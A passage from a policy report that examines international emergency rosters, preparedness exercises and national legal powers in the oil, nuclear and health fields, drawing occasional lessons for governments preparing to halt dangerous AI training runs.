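In the best-documented cases, foreign specialists arrived within days of a government asking for them, but governments sometimes took longer to ask than the specialists took to travel. The health rosters have the strongest record, with thousands of deployments since 2000. Countries have used the nuclear roster far less, and the oil-industry specialists who would help the IEA redirect cargoes have only practised doing so.

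### How a roster works

The people on a standing roster have jobs elsewhere, so an agency has to borrow them. In the IAEA's Response and Assistance Network (RANET), governments register teams that can travel, specialists who can help from home and equipment they could lend. Other governments have been able to look these up in an online database since 2013, according to the IAEA. Registering does not commit a country to send anyone. The United Arab Emirates has registered skills in five areas, but any request must go through its national approval process, according to Hit 96.7's *UAE helps strengthen international nuclear emergency response*.

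Some rosters also set minimum standards. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, many foreign medical teams arrived without the skills or equipment they needed. The WHO responded with its Emergency Medical Teams scheme, in which assessors check teams in advance and classify them by the care they can provide. Type 1 teams treat outpatients, Type 2 teams add surgery and hospital beds, and Type 3 teams run a referral hospital with intensive care. Teams have to bring their own food, water and power, so that they don't use up what survivors need. In RANET, radiation readings from two national teams are hard to combine if the teams measure differently. The IAEA started writing guidelines on making measurements compatible after Fukushima.

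The Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN), which the WHO coordinates, finds experts through its partner institutions. The affected country and the WHO assess the outbreak and draft a request that lists the skills needed and the length of the assignment. The request goes to a named contact at each partner institution, who looks for suitable staff and offers them. Once an expert is selected, the WHO arranges the briefing and travel. Most experts stay for about a month, then return to their usual jobs. Their employers keep paying their salaries and have to cover their work, while the WHO normally pays for travel, living costs and insurance.

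Helpers also need legal protection abroad. Under the Assistance Convention, the host country must give foreign teams immunity from its courts for their work. Unless the governments agree otherwise, it must also handle claims for damage the teams cause and compensate them for injuries. But countries could opt out of these clauses when they joined, so some teams would need a separate agreement before leaving. In 2013 the IAEA expected legal and liability issues to "remain a challenge".

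### How large are the rosters, and how often do they send people?

| Roster | Size | Record | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RANET | 43 countries in 2024 | Occasional missions | No typical figure published |
| GOARN | Over 310 institutions | 3,635 experts sent, 2000–24 | Days, if the host agrees |
| Emergency Medical Teams | More than 40 classified teams | Frequent, mainly after disasters | One to three days for the lightest teams |
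| Oil-industry specialists | Seven in the 1976 test | Tests only | Unknown |

RANET has grown slowly. Denmark became its 30th member in 2016 (IAEA, 2016), and membership had reached 43 by March 2024, according to Aletihad's *UAE joins International Atomic Energy Agency Response and Assistance Network* (2024). That is about a third of the countries and organisations that belong to the Assistance Convention. Its work is usually small in scale. In October 2010, for example, a Mexican team inspected a recovered caesium source in Honduras. The IAEA sent only one assistance mission of any kind in 2020.

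GOARN's 3,635 experts took part in 184 operations in 118 countries and territories. They worked about 121,000 days, which means that about 13 people were in the field worldwide on an average day. Deployments are often tiny. The WHO reported that three specialists spent three weeks in Fiji helping it prepare for dengue. Britain's rapid support team, which belongs to the network, typically sends one to four people for six to ten weeks, according to UK-PHRST's *Ed Newman appointed GOARN Steering Committee co-chair*. So GOARN mainly supplies advice and scarce skills, and could not have replaced the thousands of community health workers Congo lost before the 2026 Ebola outbreak.

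Emergency Medical Teams can quickly bring far more people. By 14 February 2023, eight days after the earthquakes in Türkiye and Syria, 22 teams had reached Türkiye. An earthquake is a favourable case, though, because nobody doubts that it has happened and the government has little reason to hide it.

### Two deployments, day by day

The best-dated nuclear deployment is the IAEA's own mission to Japan in 2011, which did not use RANET. Most of these dates come from a presentation by the head of the agency's emergency centre (Buglova, in *IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre*):

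- **11 March:** The IAEA offers help two hours after the earthquake.
- **15 March:** Japan asks for experts in environmental monitoring and health.
- **18 March:** The agency's radiation monitoring teams begin their deployment.
- **26 March:** Food safety specialists from the IAEA and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization begin a six-day visit.
- **18 April:** The monitoring deployment ends.

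The first teams were in Japan seven days after the accident began and three days after Japan requested them, so more than half of the delay came before the request. RANET might have been slower, because the IAEA would have had to find teams in several countries and wait for their governments to approve.

For an outbreak, SARS in Vietnam in 2003 is a good example, because the response began with a single doctor and ended in success:

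- **28 February:** Carlo Urbani, a WHO doctor in Hanoi, reports an unusual pneumonia at a private hospital.
- **9 March:** Urbani and a colleague meet health officials for several hours and press them to isolate patients and accept foreign help. The government agrees.
- **Mid-March:** Foreign specialists in epidemiology and infection control join the response.
- **29 March:** Urbani dies of SARS.
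- **28 April:** The WHO announces that Vietnam is the first country to have contained its outbreak.

Here too, reaching agreement took longer than flying people in. Vietnam had only 63 cases, most of them linked to one hospital, so the foreign specialists had a manageable task and deserve only part of the credit for the outcome.

China responded very differently to the same disease. A WHO team reached Beijing in late March but could not do its work for more than a week, until the government let it travel to Guangdong, the province where SARS had first appeared some four months earlier.

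### What limits the rosters

The most serious weakness of rosters is that a worldwide crisis creates demand for the same experts everywhere at once. GOARN made 78 deployments for SARS in China, Singapore and Vietnam. For COVID-19 it made only 89 to, from or within the Western Pacific, the WHO region that includes those countries, even though the disease infected vastly more people and lasted for years instead of months. Closed borders partly explain this, and some experts could help by video, but the institutions that lend epidemiologists also needed them at home. A roster works best when the emergency leaves most of its members unaffected, which might not be the case if several countries discovered dangerous AI training runs at the same time.

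GOARN also relies on fewer institutions than it has members. Only 64 partners supplied the 408 deployments that involved the Western Pacific between 2000 and 2024, and five of them supplied more than a third. Two of those five were WHO offices, and another was the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The United States left the WHO in January 2026. *WHO Welcomes US States to its Global Disease Outbreaks Network* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that California, Illinois, New York State and New York City have since joined GOARN on their own. They can fill some of the gap, but their first duty is to their own residents.

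Rosters don't always supply the skills an emergency requires. Half of the 408 deployments were for epidemiology and surveillance, and few were for logistics or communicating with the public. It is unclear whether countries didn't ask for those skills or the network couldn't supply them. RANET had a clearer gap, since it did not cover advice on damaged nuclear plants until after Fukushima.

Countries may also have more help to offer than they have registered. According to the IAEA, in exercises in 2012 and 2013 several countries offered help although they had not joined RANET, or offered kinds of help they had not registered. The same happened during the Fukushima accident. Someone then has to check during the emergency whether the team is competent and its equipment compatible, checks that a roster is supposed to cover beforehand.

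Money is a less obvious constraint. GOARN costs the WHO little because partners pay the salaries, but this arrangement favours rich institutions and short missions. A university that can spare an epidemiologist for four weeks may refuse to do so for six months. During COVID-19 one expert spent 191 days in Papua New Guinea, but the median stay was 27 days.

RANET and GOARN also have to wait for a request, so they are least useful when a government is trying to hide something.

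### Borrowing experts from the companies

The oil specialists work for the companies whose business the emergency measures would disrupt. Those who would match offers of oil in Paris form the IEA's Industry Supply Advisory Group, which would also advise on which offers to accept and check that companies carried them out. According to the IEA's history, they would remain company employees but answer only to the agency while they served.

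The first test, in 1976, used a mock group of seven oil-company experts, according to GAO's *U.S. Oil Companies' Involvement in the International Energy Program* (1977). No emergency has required the real group to match cargoes, so nobody knows how quickly it could assemble. The tests are weak evidence of its speed because companies knew the dates well in advance and governments spent a year and a half designing the 1985 test.

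That test does show what the group could do once it was in Paris. GAO's *Assessment of U.S. Participation in the Fifth Allocation System Test* (1987) reports that the group handled 757 offers and redirected, on paper, about 195 million barrels over three months of simulated supply, or 2.1 million barrels a day. This was more than the agency expected to need in a real crisis. When the organisers cancelled 24 of the matches to make the test harder, the group rematched about 11 million barrels in two and a half days.

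The test also showed why governments wanted industry experts. The US Department of Energy had invented cargoes to represent smaller companies that were not taking part, and the group noticed that some of the ships were taking too long to arrive. Some companies offered crude that the intended buyer could not use, for example because it contained too much metal. An official matching offers to requests on a spreadsheet might not realise that the refinery couldn't process the crude.

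But a company expert has divided loyalties. The group would see rivals' confidential shipping plans, and its advice could determine whose cargo was diverted and who bought it. Even an honest expert might find an employer's objections more persuasive than a competitor's. The GAO noted that governments made the final decisions at the IEA but that "industry's influence is significant". The agency's Industry Advisory Board, a permanent panel of oil companies, began the campaign that led governments to drop the sharing system's price limits in 1983. There was a good case for the change, but the companies also stood to earn more from it.

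Companies could also refuse to cooperate. GAO's *Assessment of U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency's Fourth Test* (1983) reported that most major American oil companies said they would not volunteer oil unless their domestic competitors had to share the burden. The 1985 test avoided this problem because the US government told companies to "volunteer" very large amounts, and nobody had to negotiate a price. It therefore tested the experts' skill much better than their employers' willingness to cooperate.

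The IEA's main safeguard is that its executive director must approve each deal the industry group arranges. The agency also controls the most sensitive data. In 1985 its own staff took over resolving conflicts between countries' import and export figures, and the group recommended that they continue to do so. The way a conflict was resolved could turn a country that was owed oil into one that had to give it up. American and European officials would also monitor meetings for illegal cooperation between competitors, although the group complained that the American requirements were a burden.

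These safeguards would be harder to apply to an AI halt. Inspectors would need people who understand how a particular company trains its models and where it might hide a run, and many of those people work for the company. An oil company that diverts a cargo still gets paid for it, whereas an AI company's engineers would be helping to stop their employer's most valuable project. Governments could hire such engineers permanently, but the engineers' knowledge of the company's systems would soon go out of date. Engineers borrowed from a rival would have more current knowledge, but the rival would get to see a competitor's secrets and would have a reason to exaggerate the danger.

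## Do exercises keep an unused regime working?

Exercises keep the routine parts of a standby regime working, because staff learn the procedures and find faults in the equipment. They show much less about whether a government would take a decision with serious downsides, since organisers usually leave that decision out or assume that somebody has already taken it. In 1991 IEA members carried out the kind of measures they had practised. Britain, by contrast, had found many of its weaknesses in an exercise before COVID-19 but had corrected only some of them.

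### Four kinds of exercise

| Kind | What participants do | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Communication check | Receive a message and confirm it | Whether they may act on it |
| Table-top discussion | Talk through an invented emergency | Whether systems and equipment work |
| Simulation with realistic data | Do their emergency jobs, using real procedures and figures | How they would behave with money or lives at stake |
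| Field exercise | Send people and equipment | Whether they could keep going for months |

The IEA ran seven tests of its Emergency Sharing System between 1976 and 1992, most of them long simulations. The first took place in Paris from 4 October to 18 November 1976, according to GAO. Companies offered cargoes and industry experts matched them, but no oil moved and motorists did not have to drive less.

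When members came to rely on releasing stocks instead of sharing oil, the agency replaced these tests with shorter Emergency Response Exercises. The OECD's *Compendium of International Organisations' Practices* describes the current version, which normally takes place every two years. Officials in their own capitals first answer emails to test communications and data. Delegates then spend two days in Paris working through an invented disruption. A retired oil-industry expert usually leads the exercise, and agency staff act in videos that present the crisis. IEA (2018) reported that 44 countries took part in February 2018. The agency postponed the 2020 exercise because of the pandemic. The tenth exercise, in November 2024, drew more than 100 delegates, according to the IEA.

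The IAEA has three levels of "convention exercise", or ConvEx. ConvEx-1 checks communications, ConvEx-2 practises particular parts of the response, and ConvEx-3, held every three to five years, simulates a severe emergency from start to finish. ConvEx-2 exercises can still be substantial. The IAEA reported that in one of them, eight countries sent field teams to Romania and 30 activated their emergency centres.

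The WHO's recent multi-country exercises simulate a pandemic. The first Exercise Polaris, in April 2025, involved a fictional virus and more than 15 countries, according to *WHO brings countries together to test collective pandemic response* (2025). The exercise was the first test of the Global Health Emergency Corps, a framework for coordinating countries' emergency staff and sending experts where they are needed.

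### An eight-week oil crisis, 1983

The IEA's fourth test is unusually well documented because an American senator asked GAO to monitor it. All 21 members took part in May and June 1983, after 17 months of preparation. In the scenario, a partial blockage of the Strait of Hormuz halved supplies from the Persian Gulf, and sabotage cut Nigerian supplies by three-quarters. Members lost 16 per cent of their oil, or 4.9 million barrels a day, more than the 7 per cent loss that activates the sharing system.

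The United States had to manage with 2.4 mb/d less than the 16 mb/d it normally used. More than half of that reduction came from its duty to send oil to other members. The Department of Energy decided to rely on higher prices to reduce demand. It assumed that crude would rise from $38 to $98 a barrel within two months and that Americans would then cut their consumption by exactly the amount needed. It also planned to keep buying oil for the Strategic Petroleum Reserve throughout the crisis.

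State officials and congressional participants objected to those purchases. Two weeks into the test, the department announced that most foreign suppliers had cancelled their deliveries to the reserve because of events beyond their control. Over two-thirds of this oil came from Britain, where the scenario had disrupted nothing, and the British government refused to change its export figures to match. The assumed cancellations reduced the amount of oil the United States had to share by 54 per cent, from 6.8 million tonnes to 3.1 million. A department official called them a quick way to stop filling the reserve in the test. Some IEA officials and observers suspected that the aim was to reduce what the United States owed.

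American companies then offered 8.1 million tonnes, and the department concluded that voluntary sharing worked. But one company had offered more oil than it had imported in all of 1981. It had not reduced its stocks as the scenario required, and it was counting on a better price abroad. The IEA could match only 3.9 million tonnes of American offers with other countries' requests, which covered the reduced obligation but was well short of the original one.

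The official who managed the American response day to day admitted he had not read the test guide until after the test began. The administration's senior economic policymakers did not take an active part. When state governments asked for help with unemployment and fuel costs, nobody with authority over economic policy could answer them. The states simulated passing a relief bill through Congress, but the bill reached the imaginary president only as the test was ending.

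Despite this poor performance, the exercise was useful. Even the favourable *Appraisal report of the International Energy Agency Fourth Allocation Systems Test (AST-4)* credited the test with revealing problems that would otherwise have been harder to see. The United States agreed to be one of the first countries to have its emergency plans reviewed by the IEA. During that review, the United States clarified that it would draw on its reserve early and heavily in a major disruption, which reassured other members.

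### How the next test became easier

Other proposed reforms made less progress. The US House Committee on Government Operations' *Preparing for the next energy crisis* (1984) criticised the administration for relying on market forces with no standby plan to reduce demand or allocate oil at home. The committee wanted the next test to involve the states, examine American policy realistically, and try out a public information campaign and a way to share the burden among companies. According to GAO's *International Energy Agency* (1987), the Department of Energy carried out two of the committee's ten recommendations and attempted one more.

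Instead, the United States persuaded other members to limit the 1985 test mainly to training people in international procedures. An internal briefing listed minimising controversy as one of the American objectives, although several officials denied this to GAO. The final design did not require governments to test their domestic programmes, simulate price negotiations or order companies to deliver oil. No test had included such compulsory orders, which are the sharing system's last resort.

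Administration officials defended the narrower test by saying that an exercise could not reproduce the panic of a real shortage, so the results would mislead people about which policies worked. GAO accepted part of this, but pointed out that armies and market researchers regularly study people's reactions in artificial settings. It also thought a test could show whether officials could carry out a policy, even if it could not show how consumers would respond. GAO's argument is stronger, especially on compulsory orders, because the department had no tested procedure for issuing them and collecting the necessary company data could have taken up to two months.

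Other governments resisted the most artificial American proposals. One would have let every country assume that it had cut consumption by the required amount. Another would have banned countries from using their reserves during the test. Governments that had paid for large stocks found this proposal embarrassing.

The tests' most important omission was the decision to activate the sharing system. They began with the system already in operation and assumed that governments had agreed to use it. In 1984 American officials suggested adding an earlier phase in which members would decide how to respond to the disruption, and the IEA's staff drafted a plan. The United States then turned against the idea, partly because its officials feared that other countries' reluctance to release stocks in a test would set a bad precedent for a real crisis. Companies and officials therefore became skilled at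 operating the system, but governments never activated it.

### A reactor accident and a fictional bacterium

The latest ConvEx-3 took place on 24 and 25 June 2025 and simulated a severe accident at Romania's Cernavodă nuclear power plant. More than 75 countries and 10 international organisations took part over 36 hours, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025). The previous exercise at this level was held in 2021 with the United Arab Emirates (WHO, 2025).

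The 2025 exercise combined a simulation with fieldwork. Participants exchanged information about a large radioactive release and decided how to protect people. Bulgaria and Moldova coordinated their protective measures so that people on different sides of a border would not receive conflicting instructions. The organisers added cyber threats and an expanded social media simulator. Teams from seven countries measured radiation from the air and on the ground under the IAEA's assistance network. The NEA, the OECD's nuclear agency, practised collecting and reporting the measures taken by countries outside Romania, which addresses one source of confusion after Fukushima.

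On the day the exercise ended, the IAEA called it a success and named no failures. That is weak evidence of how well anyone performed, because the IAEA had yet to collect participants' comments. It planned to do so over the following weeks and to use the final report to prepare for a conference that December.

The IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Emergency Preparedness* announced the host, the plant and the dates when registration opened, so participants knew all three in advance. Such notice is reasonable when dozens of countries have to arrange staff, aircraft and field teams, but it also gives every office time to check its telephone numbers and put experienced people on duty.

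The choice of host is a more serious limitation. Romania volunteered, and the simulated release was so large that it clearly required warning other countries. The Notification Convention has worked worst when a government had something to hide or could argue that a release was harmless abroad. An exercise could test such cases more closely by giving a regulator ambiguous readings from a secret site and seeing whether it warned anyone. Even then, the regulator would know that a warning during an exercise could not hurt the country's exports.

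Exercise Polaris II, held on 22 and 23 April 2026, simulated the spread of a new bacterium between countries. More than 600 experts from 26 countries and areas took part, along with 25 partner agencies, according to the WHO's *Countries showcase global health emergency response and coordination capacities* (2026). They included officials from Indonesia, Malaysia, Brazil and Colombia, according to PAHO's *The Region of the Americas continues to strengthen its pandemic response capacity* (2026). Channel Africa's *WHO simulation "Polaris II" tests pandemic readiness across 26 countries* reported that each country had to activate its own emergency coordination structure. This made the exercise more demanding than a discussion in one room. It was also larger than the first Polaris, which tested the same framework a year earlier.

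The first suspected patient in the 2026 Ebola epidemic fell ill two days after the Polaris II exercise ended. But the epidemic is weak evidence of the exercise's value, because practice in coordinating ministries and experts could not have prevented the missed diagnosis that delayed detection or the armed conflict that hampered the response.

### Who attends, and what happens to the lessons

The IEA's exercises today bring together newly hired officials and senior experts. Sending new officials is useful for training, because governments lose knowledge when experienced staff leave. But it makes an exercise a weaker test of what a government would do, since a junior delegate can agree to release oil stocks without any minister having considered it. Attendance figures alone therefore don't show whether an exercise was a good test.

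Exercises have led to improvements. After the third oil-sharing test in 1980, IEA members agreed to consider including prices in the next one. They argued about how to include them throughout the 17 months of preparation and left them out of the test. But they settled on a flexible pricing rule for the system itself, and the sixth test, in 1988, included some elements of pricing, according to the IEA's history. After the seventh, in 1992, the agency drew up a programme of changes and completely revised its operating manuals.

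Some problems persisted through repeated tests. GAO (1993) reports that the 1976 test had already revealed a serious potential difficulty in the need to divide the burden fairly among oil companies. Most other members created programmes for this, but the United States never did, and its position in 1992 was the same as in 1984. American officials argued that sales from the reserve would give companies enough oil to volunteer some of their own. That may be right, but it has not been tested in an emergency.

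Lessons from the IEA's recent exercises are harder to trace. Participants complete a survey, and government delegates then discuss the results in confidential meetings. Confidentiality probably makes officials more willing to admit mistakes, but it also prevents parliaments and researchers from checking whether the same mistake appears every two years. Governments preparing for an AI halt would also have to decide whether to publish their results, with the added risk that a list of failures could show a company or a rival state how to evade the halt.

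### Did practice help in 1990–91?

By the time Iraq invaded Kuwait, the IEA had tested the sharing system six times but had tested coordinated stock releases only once, in early 1988. In that test, every member worked through the administrative, logistical and legal steps needed to carry out its own measures, but the test did not involve oil companies or simulate the consultations between governments.

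The parts of the oil regime that members had practised went well in the real crisis. Eleven days after the IEA activated its plan in January 1991, government experts reported that countries had taken all the necessary actions or were taking them. The IEA regards the crisis as a "live test" of coordinated releases, and members saw no need for another simulation then.

The 1988 exercise tested only administrative steps, so it could not have settled the dispute that followed the invasion over whether to release oil reserves. Spot oil prices doubled within two months of the invasion. The United States offered to sell 5 million barrels from its own reserve, but members did not agree on a joint release until January 1991. The Oil & Gas Journal editorial *IEA SNUBS BUSH ON STRATEGIC OIL* (1990) accused the agency of conducting "periodic shortage hunts" while economies stalled. The agency replied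 in effect that there was no physical shortage.

The success of 1991 is therefore only moderate evidence for exercises. Governments had five months to prepare for a war they could see coming, which probably helped more than a paper test three years earlier. Most of the agency's practice had also been for oil sharing, which it did not use. Some of that experience was still useful, especially in collecting data from companies. But the 1985 test had left large unexplained discrepancies in countries' supply figures, and six years later, after the crisis, industry advisers found problems with data collection.

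The IAEA's response to Fukushima gives similar support. Kaiser recounts that an on-call manager saw the earthquake report and that trained staff were in the emergency centre within minutes. Exercises had prepared them to do their jobs, but could not give the agency a mandate to make forecasts, which it then lacked. Rafael Martinčič, who worked in the centre during the accident, said a decade later that every exercise still showed that countries needed to get much better at sharing information about their protective measures.

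The Hormuz crisis of 2026 fits this pattern too. The IEA had held an exercise in 2024, and sixteen months later its members agreed on a record oil release the day after their emergency meeting. Deliveries went much more slowly, but a two-day exercise in Paris can hardly test them. Members had also carried out two real releases in 2022, and that experience may explain the quick decision better than the exercise does.

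### A warning before COVID-19

Britain's Exercise Cygnus is a good contrast because both its findings and the later emergency are public. Over three days in October 2016, more than 950 people, including ministers, simulated the response to a severe influenza pandemic. Jeremy Hunt, then health secretary, later told the country's COVID-19 inquiry that officials had asked him to approve emptying intensive care units, and that he had refused. Unusually, the exercise put a terrible choice to the person who would have to make it in a real pandemic.

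The official report concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. It warned that social care might be unable to support patients whom hospitals discharged early. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, found in 2021 that by June 2020 the government had fully addressed only eight of the exercise's 22 detailed lessons. Officials had moved some of the people working on them to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal.

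Cygnus also led officials to draft an emergency bill for an influenza pandemic, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act that Parliament passed in less than a week in March 2020. But the exercise assumed that the virus would spread widely whatever the government did, so ministers got little practice in deciding whether to close schools and businesses to stop transmission, which became the central question in 2020. A smaller exercise earlier in 2016, about the coronavirus disease MERS, had raised the question of quarantine, but the government continued to plan mainly for influenza.

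Cygnus predicted fairly well what would go wrong but did little to prevent it, because finding a weakness did not give anyone the money or staff to correct it. One country's experience cannot show how often this happens. A stronger study would compare many countries' scores in an exercise with their performance in the next emergency, adjusting for wealth and the severity of the emergency. GAO's reviews of the oil tests do not attempt this. Researchers would have few real oil or nuclear emergencies to study, and they would need access to the IEA's confidential results to include its recent exercises.

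## Do governments have the legal power to carry out their emergency promises?

Governments usually have some of the legal powers they need, but those powers are often narrower than their promises, and some expire. The US president can sell oil from the national reserve by signing a finding. However, the president can order companies to send their own oil to other IEA members only after the agency activates its Emergency Sharing System, which has never happened. Some governments that answer to the WHO have little power to impose health measures inside their own states or provinces. A government can also end its promises by leaving an organization, as the United States did with the WHO in January 2026.

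### A promise abroad is not a power at home

A treaty binds only governments, so they need national law to make oil companies or travellers comply. According to the IEA's history, the Governing Board's decisions bind member countries but not companies, which have no international duty to take part in oil sharing. Unless a national statute gives a minister authority over companies' cargoes, the minister can only ask them to take part.

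Some founding members lacked such statutes in 1974. They had to obtain the necessary authority before committing fully to the treaty, and all eventually did. New Zealand passed a law for this purpose and attached the treaty's text to it (Asia Pacific Energy's *International Energy Agreement Act 1976* (1976)). Members also reported periodically on whether their laws were ready, which was sensible because emergency powers can lapse unnoticed.

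The oil-sharing rules rank companies' actions by how much compulsion they involve:

1. Companies reroute oil on their own initiative, knowing which countries the system owes oil.
2. Companies offer cargoes at the agency's request, and its executive director approves the deals.
3. Governments order companies to deliver.

Before the third step, officials from member governments consider why companies declined to volunteer, and then look for another solution. If they still conclude that only orders will work, their decision legally binds the governments concerned. A country without a statute allowing it to issue those orders would then break its promise.

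Measures to reduce consumption follow a similar order, which the IEA describes as public persuasion, then speed limits, then fuel rationing. Persuasion can work well in a crisis, when people accept the need to save oil, and it requires no new law. But a government that has only used persuasion may not discover until a severe shortage that it has no legal power to ration fuel.

### Who can release or redirect American oil?

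The main American law is the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975. Before selling oil from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve in an emergency, the president must find that a "severe energy supply interruption" or the country's IEA obligations require it. The Department of Energy's *Statutory Authority for an SPR Drawdown* sets out the test. There must be a national energy supply shortage that the president determines:

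- is, or is likely to be, an emergency of significant scope and duration
- may do major harm to national safety or the economy
- results from an interruption in imported or domestic supplies, sabotage or a natural disaster

Congress later added an alternative based on price, which lets the president act if an emergency has significantly reduced supply and caused a severe price increase that is likely to do major economic harm. For lesser shortages, the law allows releases of up to 30 million barrels over 60 days, but not if the reserve holds less than 252.4 million barrels. The energy secretary can also sell up to 5 million barrels as a test. In the autumn of 1990, before members agreed on a joint release, the United States offered 5 million barrels in what was formally a test sale.

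President Biden made a full finding in March 2022, citing a sharp fall in international business with Russia (White House's *Memorandum on Finding of a Severe Energy Supply Interruption* (2022)). The United States was a net exporter of petroleum at the time, so this was a broad reading of "national energy supply shortage". Andrews and Pirog's *The Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2012), a Congressional Research Service report, says that the meaning of a "severe energy supply interruption" has been controversial and that the law's drafters meant the reserve only for discernible physical shortages. A broad test helps a president act before a shortage arrives, but also makes it easier to use the reserve to manage prices.

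Ordering companies to send their own oil to other IEA members is much harder. The Department of Justice's *Legal Authorities Available to the President* (1982) explains that only one section of the law gives this power. To use it, the president must send Congress a rule and a finding that the country's sharing obligations require it, and must declare an international energy supply emergency. The IEA must also have activated the sharing system. The rule can then set the amounts and prices of the oil that companies must supply, for up to a year.

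Congress added the second and third conditions in 1982 to stop presidents from using the power in smaller crises. OpenJurist's *International oil allocations* shows the same two conditions in a later version of the law. As a result, the president cannot use the power when IEA members choose a collective action instead of oil sharing. In 2026 the president could sell or lend government oil, but could not use this section to make American refiners supply diesel to Europe.

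Even after activation, the law might not settle how American companies should divide the burden. The Department of Justice thought the president could probably justify a limited scheme for companies to share the losses if they would not cooperate without one. It was less sure that the law would support nationwide controls on oil supplies and prices.

### A promise to cut consumption, and a repealed law

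The 1975 law originally also required the president to prepare energy conservation plans, which Congress had to approve. But the plans could not include rationing, taxes or measures on fuel prices, the strongest ways of cutting consumption. A separate power to prepare for rationing expired in September 1981. OpenJurist's *Authorities With Respect to International Energy Program* records that Congress repealed the conservation sections in November 2000.

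The United States no longer has the law it passed to carry out its promise to cut oil consumption by 7 or 10 per cent. Other laws might help, such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct supplies of materials, but usually only for reasons connected to national defence. The treaty also lets a country draw on surplus reserves instead of cutting demand, and since the United States has no required reserve, all its emergency oil could count as surplus.

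That would work for less than six months, even if the country needed the reserve's oil for nothing else. The country uses about 20 million barrels a day, so a 7 per cent cut is 1.4 million barrels a day, and the reserve should hold 243 million barrels after the 2026 release.

The Department of Justice listed all these powers because Congress ordered it to in 1982, a few months after President Reagan vetoed a bill to create standby controls on oil supplies and prices. The department's lawyers warned that a memo about hypothetical emergencies was "of limited utility", because so much would depend on the facts. The memo still identified which powers existed, what would activate each one and where the gaps were. A similar memo on AI would be an inexpensive first step towards being ready for a halt.

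### Britain: using oil that companies own

Britain relies on companies to hold its emergency oil. Under the Energy Act 1976, ministers can direct oil companies to keep minimum stocks. When IEA members act together in an emergency, ministers lower the minimum so that companies can sell the difference. The IEA points out that company stocks are already in the supply chain and can reach buyers very quickly. In 2005, IEA members made 60 million barrels available, 23 million of them this way. But companies may have no commercial reason to sell, as the 2011 release showed.

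Under a stronger power in the same Act, ministers can direct how companies produce, supply and use fuel once the government has made a formal order, either because of an emergency or to meet its IEA obligations. The government made such an order on 11 September 2000, when farmers and lorry drivers were blockading refineries over fuel taxes. Few tankers moved over the next two days, and normal deliveries resumed only after the protesters withdrew. The government could make the order quickly because Parliament had passed the law decades earlier, but ministers could not use it to make frightened or sympathetic drivers leave the depots.

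### Why oil companies needed antitrust protection

To share oil in an emergency, competing companies would have to discuss confidential shipping plans and arrange who sells to whom, which in normal times could look like a cartel. American antitrust law lets private parties sue for three times their losses, so a company could face huge claims for doing what governments had asked. Some companies delayed joining the IEA's early preparations until officials in Washington and Brussels dealt with this risk.

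In 1975, Congress created a defence against antitrust lawsuits for companies that take part in IEA emergency work. To use it, a company must first join a voluntary agreement that the Attorney General has approved. If sued, it must then show that its actions were part of an approved plan, followed the rules and were not meant to injure competition. According to the text of the law on GovInfo, this is the only route to antitrust protection for such work. The law also protects companies that break a contract mainly because of such a plan or an international energy supply emergency. The FTC says that it and the Justice Department help to develop and monitor these agreements.

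Congress deliberately kept the protection narrow. The Department of Justice says that the Ford administration and the chairman of the Senate's antitrust subcommittee asked for a defence that did not cover deals to share or price oil within the United States. This limited the risk that companies would use a crisis to fix prices at home, but it left them unprotected if they shared the burden among themselves.

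The narrow wording caused trouble in 1990. The defence covered oil sharing but not joint releases of stocks, which the United States had persuaded other members to adopt in 1984. The IEA therefore could not ask American companies specifically about its Gulf War plan while preparing it, according to the Department of Energy's *Voluntary Agreement and Plan of Action to Implement the International Energy Program* (1998). Congress did not extend the defence to government-controlled stocks until 1998. The plan worked anyway, perhaps because governments could sell their own oil without much help from companies.

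The American defence also had expiry dates. It first lasted two years, and later renewals left a brief gap and longer periods of uncertainty. GAO noted that the authority for American participation would end on 30 June 1985 unless Congress extended it. During the Gulf crisis it nearly expired again before a renewal took effect. Regular expiry makes legislators reconsider a risky exemption, but it also means the exemption could expire during an emergency.

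Europe began more informally, with a letter. In 1976 Mr Schlieder, the European Commission's head of competition policy, wrote that the oil companies' planned cooperation was not in itself incompatible with European rules, provided they met certain conditions. By the early 1980s the companies doubted that his letter would protect them if a government or a private party sued. They applied for a formal exemption, which the Commission granted in December 1983 for ten years and extended for another ten in 1994.

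In 1986 the IEA also changed its own procedures to reduce the legal risk. It let companies submit prearranged deals at almost any time in the monthly cycle, instead of only during a brief period.

### A court waiting for its first case

Companies also worried about disputes with customers. If a government ordered a company to divert a tanker from its regular buyer to a refinery it had never dealt with, the regular buyer might claim damages. The refinery might refuse to pay for the detour or dispute the price.

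In 1977 the IEA's panel of oil companies proposed a Dispute Settlement Centre modelled on the World Bank's tribunal for disputes between investors and governments. It would have heard claims against governments as well as claims between companies. Governments refused to accept liability for the costs of their orders. The Governing Board created a centre in July 1980, but it could hear only disputes between the parties to an oil sale or exchange, and only if both agreed in writing to arbitration. A government that ordered a delivery could let the supplier insist on arbitration as a condition of the deal.

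The centre had a panel of arbitrators ready but had heard no cases by the mid-1990s, because it could hear only disputes arising from oil sharing, which members never used. Its record therefore doesn't show how well it would work. Members did not extend this legal safeguard to the stock releases they came to prefer, though releases need it less because most buyers of government oil buy voluntarily.

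### Quarantine powers and federal governments

The International Health Regulations let countries examine, vaccinate or isolate travellers who pose an imminent risk, but only in accordance with national law. In the United States, federal officials can detain people who arrive from abroad or travel between states if they may have a disease on a list that the president sets. SARS was not on the list when it spread in 2003, so President Bush had to add it that April. In 2014 President Obama replaced the entry with a broader category of severe respiratory diseases. On 31 January 2020, the federal government could therefore quarantine 195 people evacuated from Wuhan without a new presidential order.

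Federal power is much weaker inside the country, where states make most decisions about quarantine and closing businesses. In October 2014 New Jersey confined Kaci Hickox, a nurse who had returned from treating Ebola patients in Sierra Leone and had no symptoms, although federal guidance did not call for it. In April 2020 President Trump claimed total authority over when states would reopen, then said the next day that governors would decide. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the federal public health agency could not use its quarantine law to stop landlords from evicting tenants.

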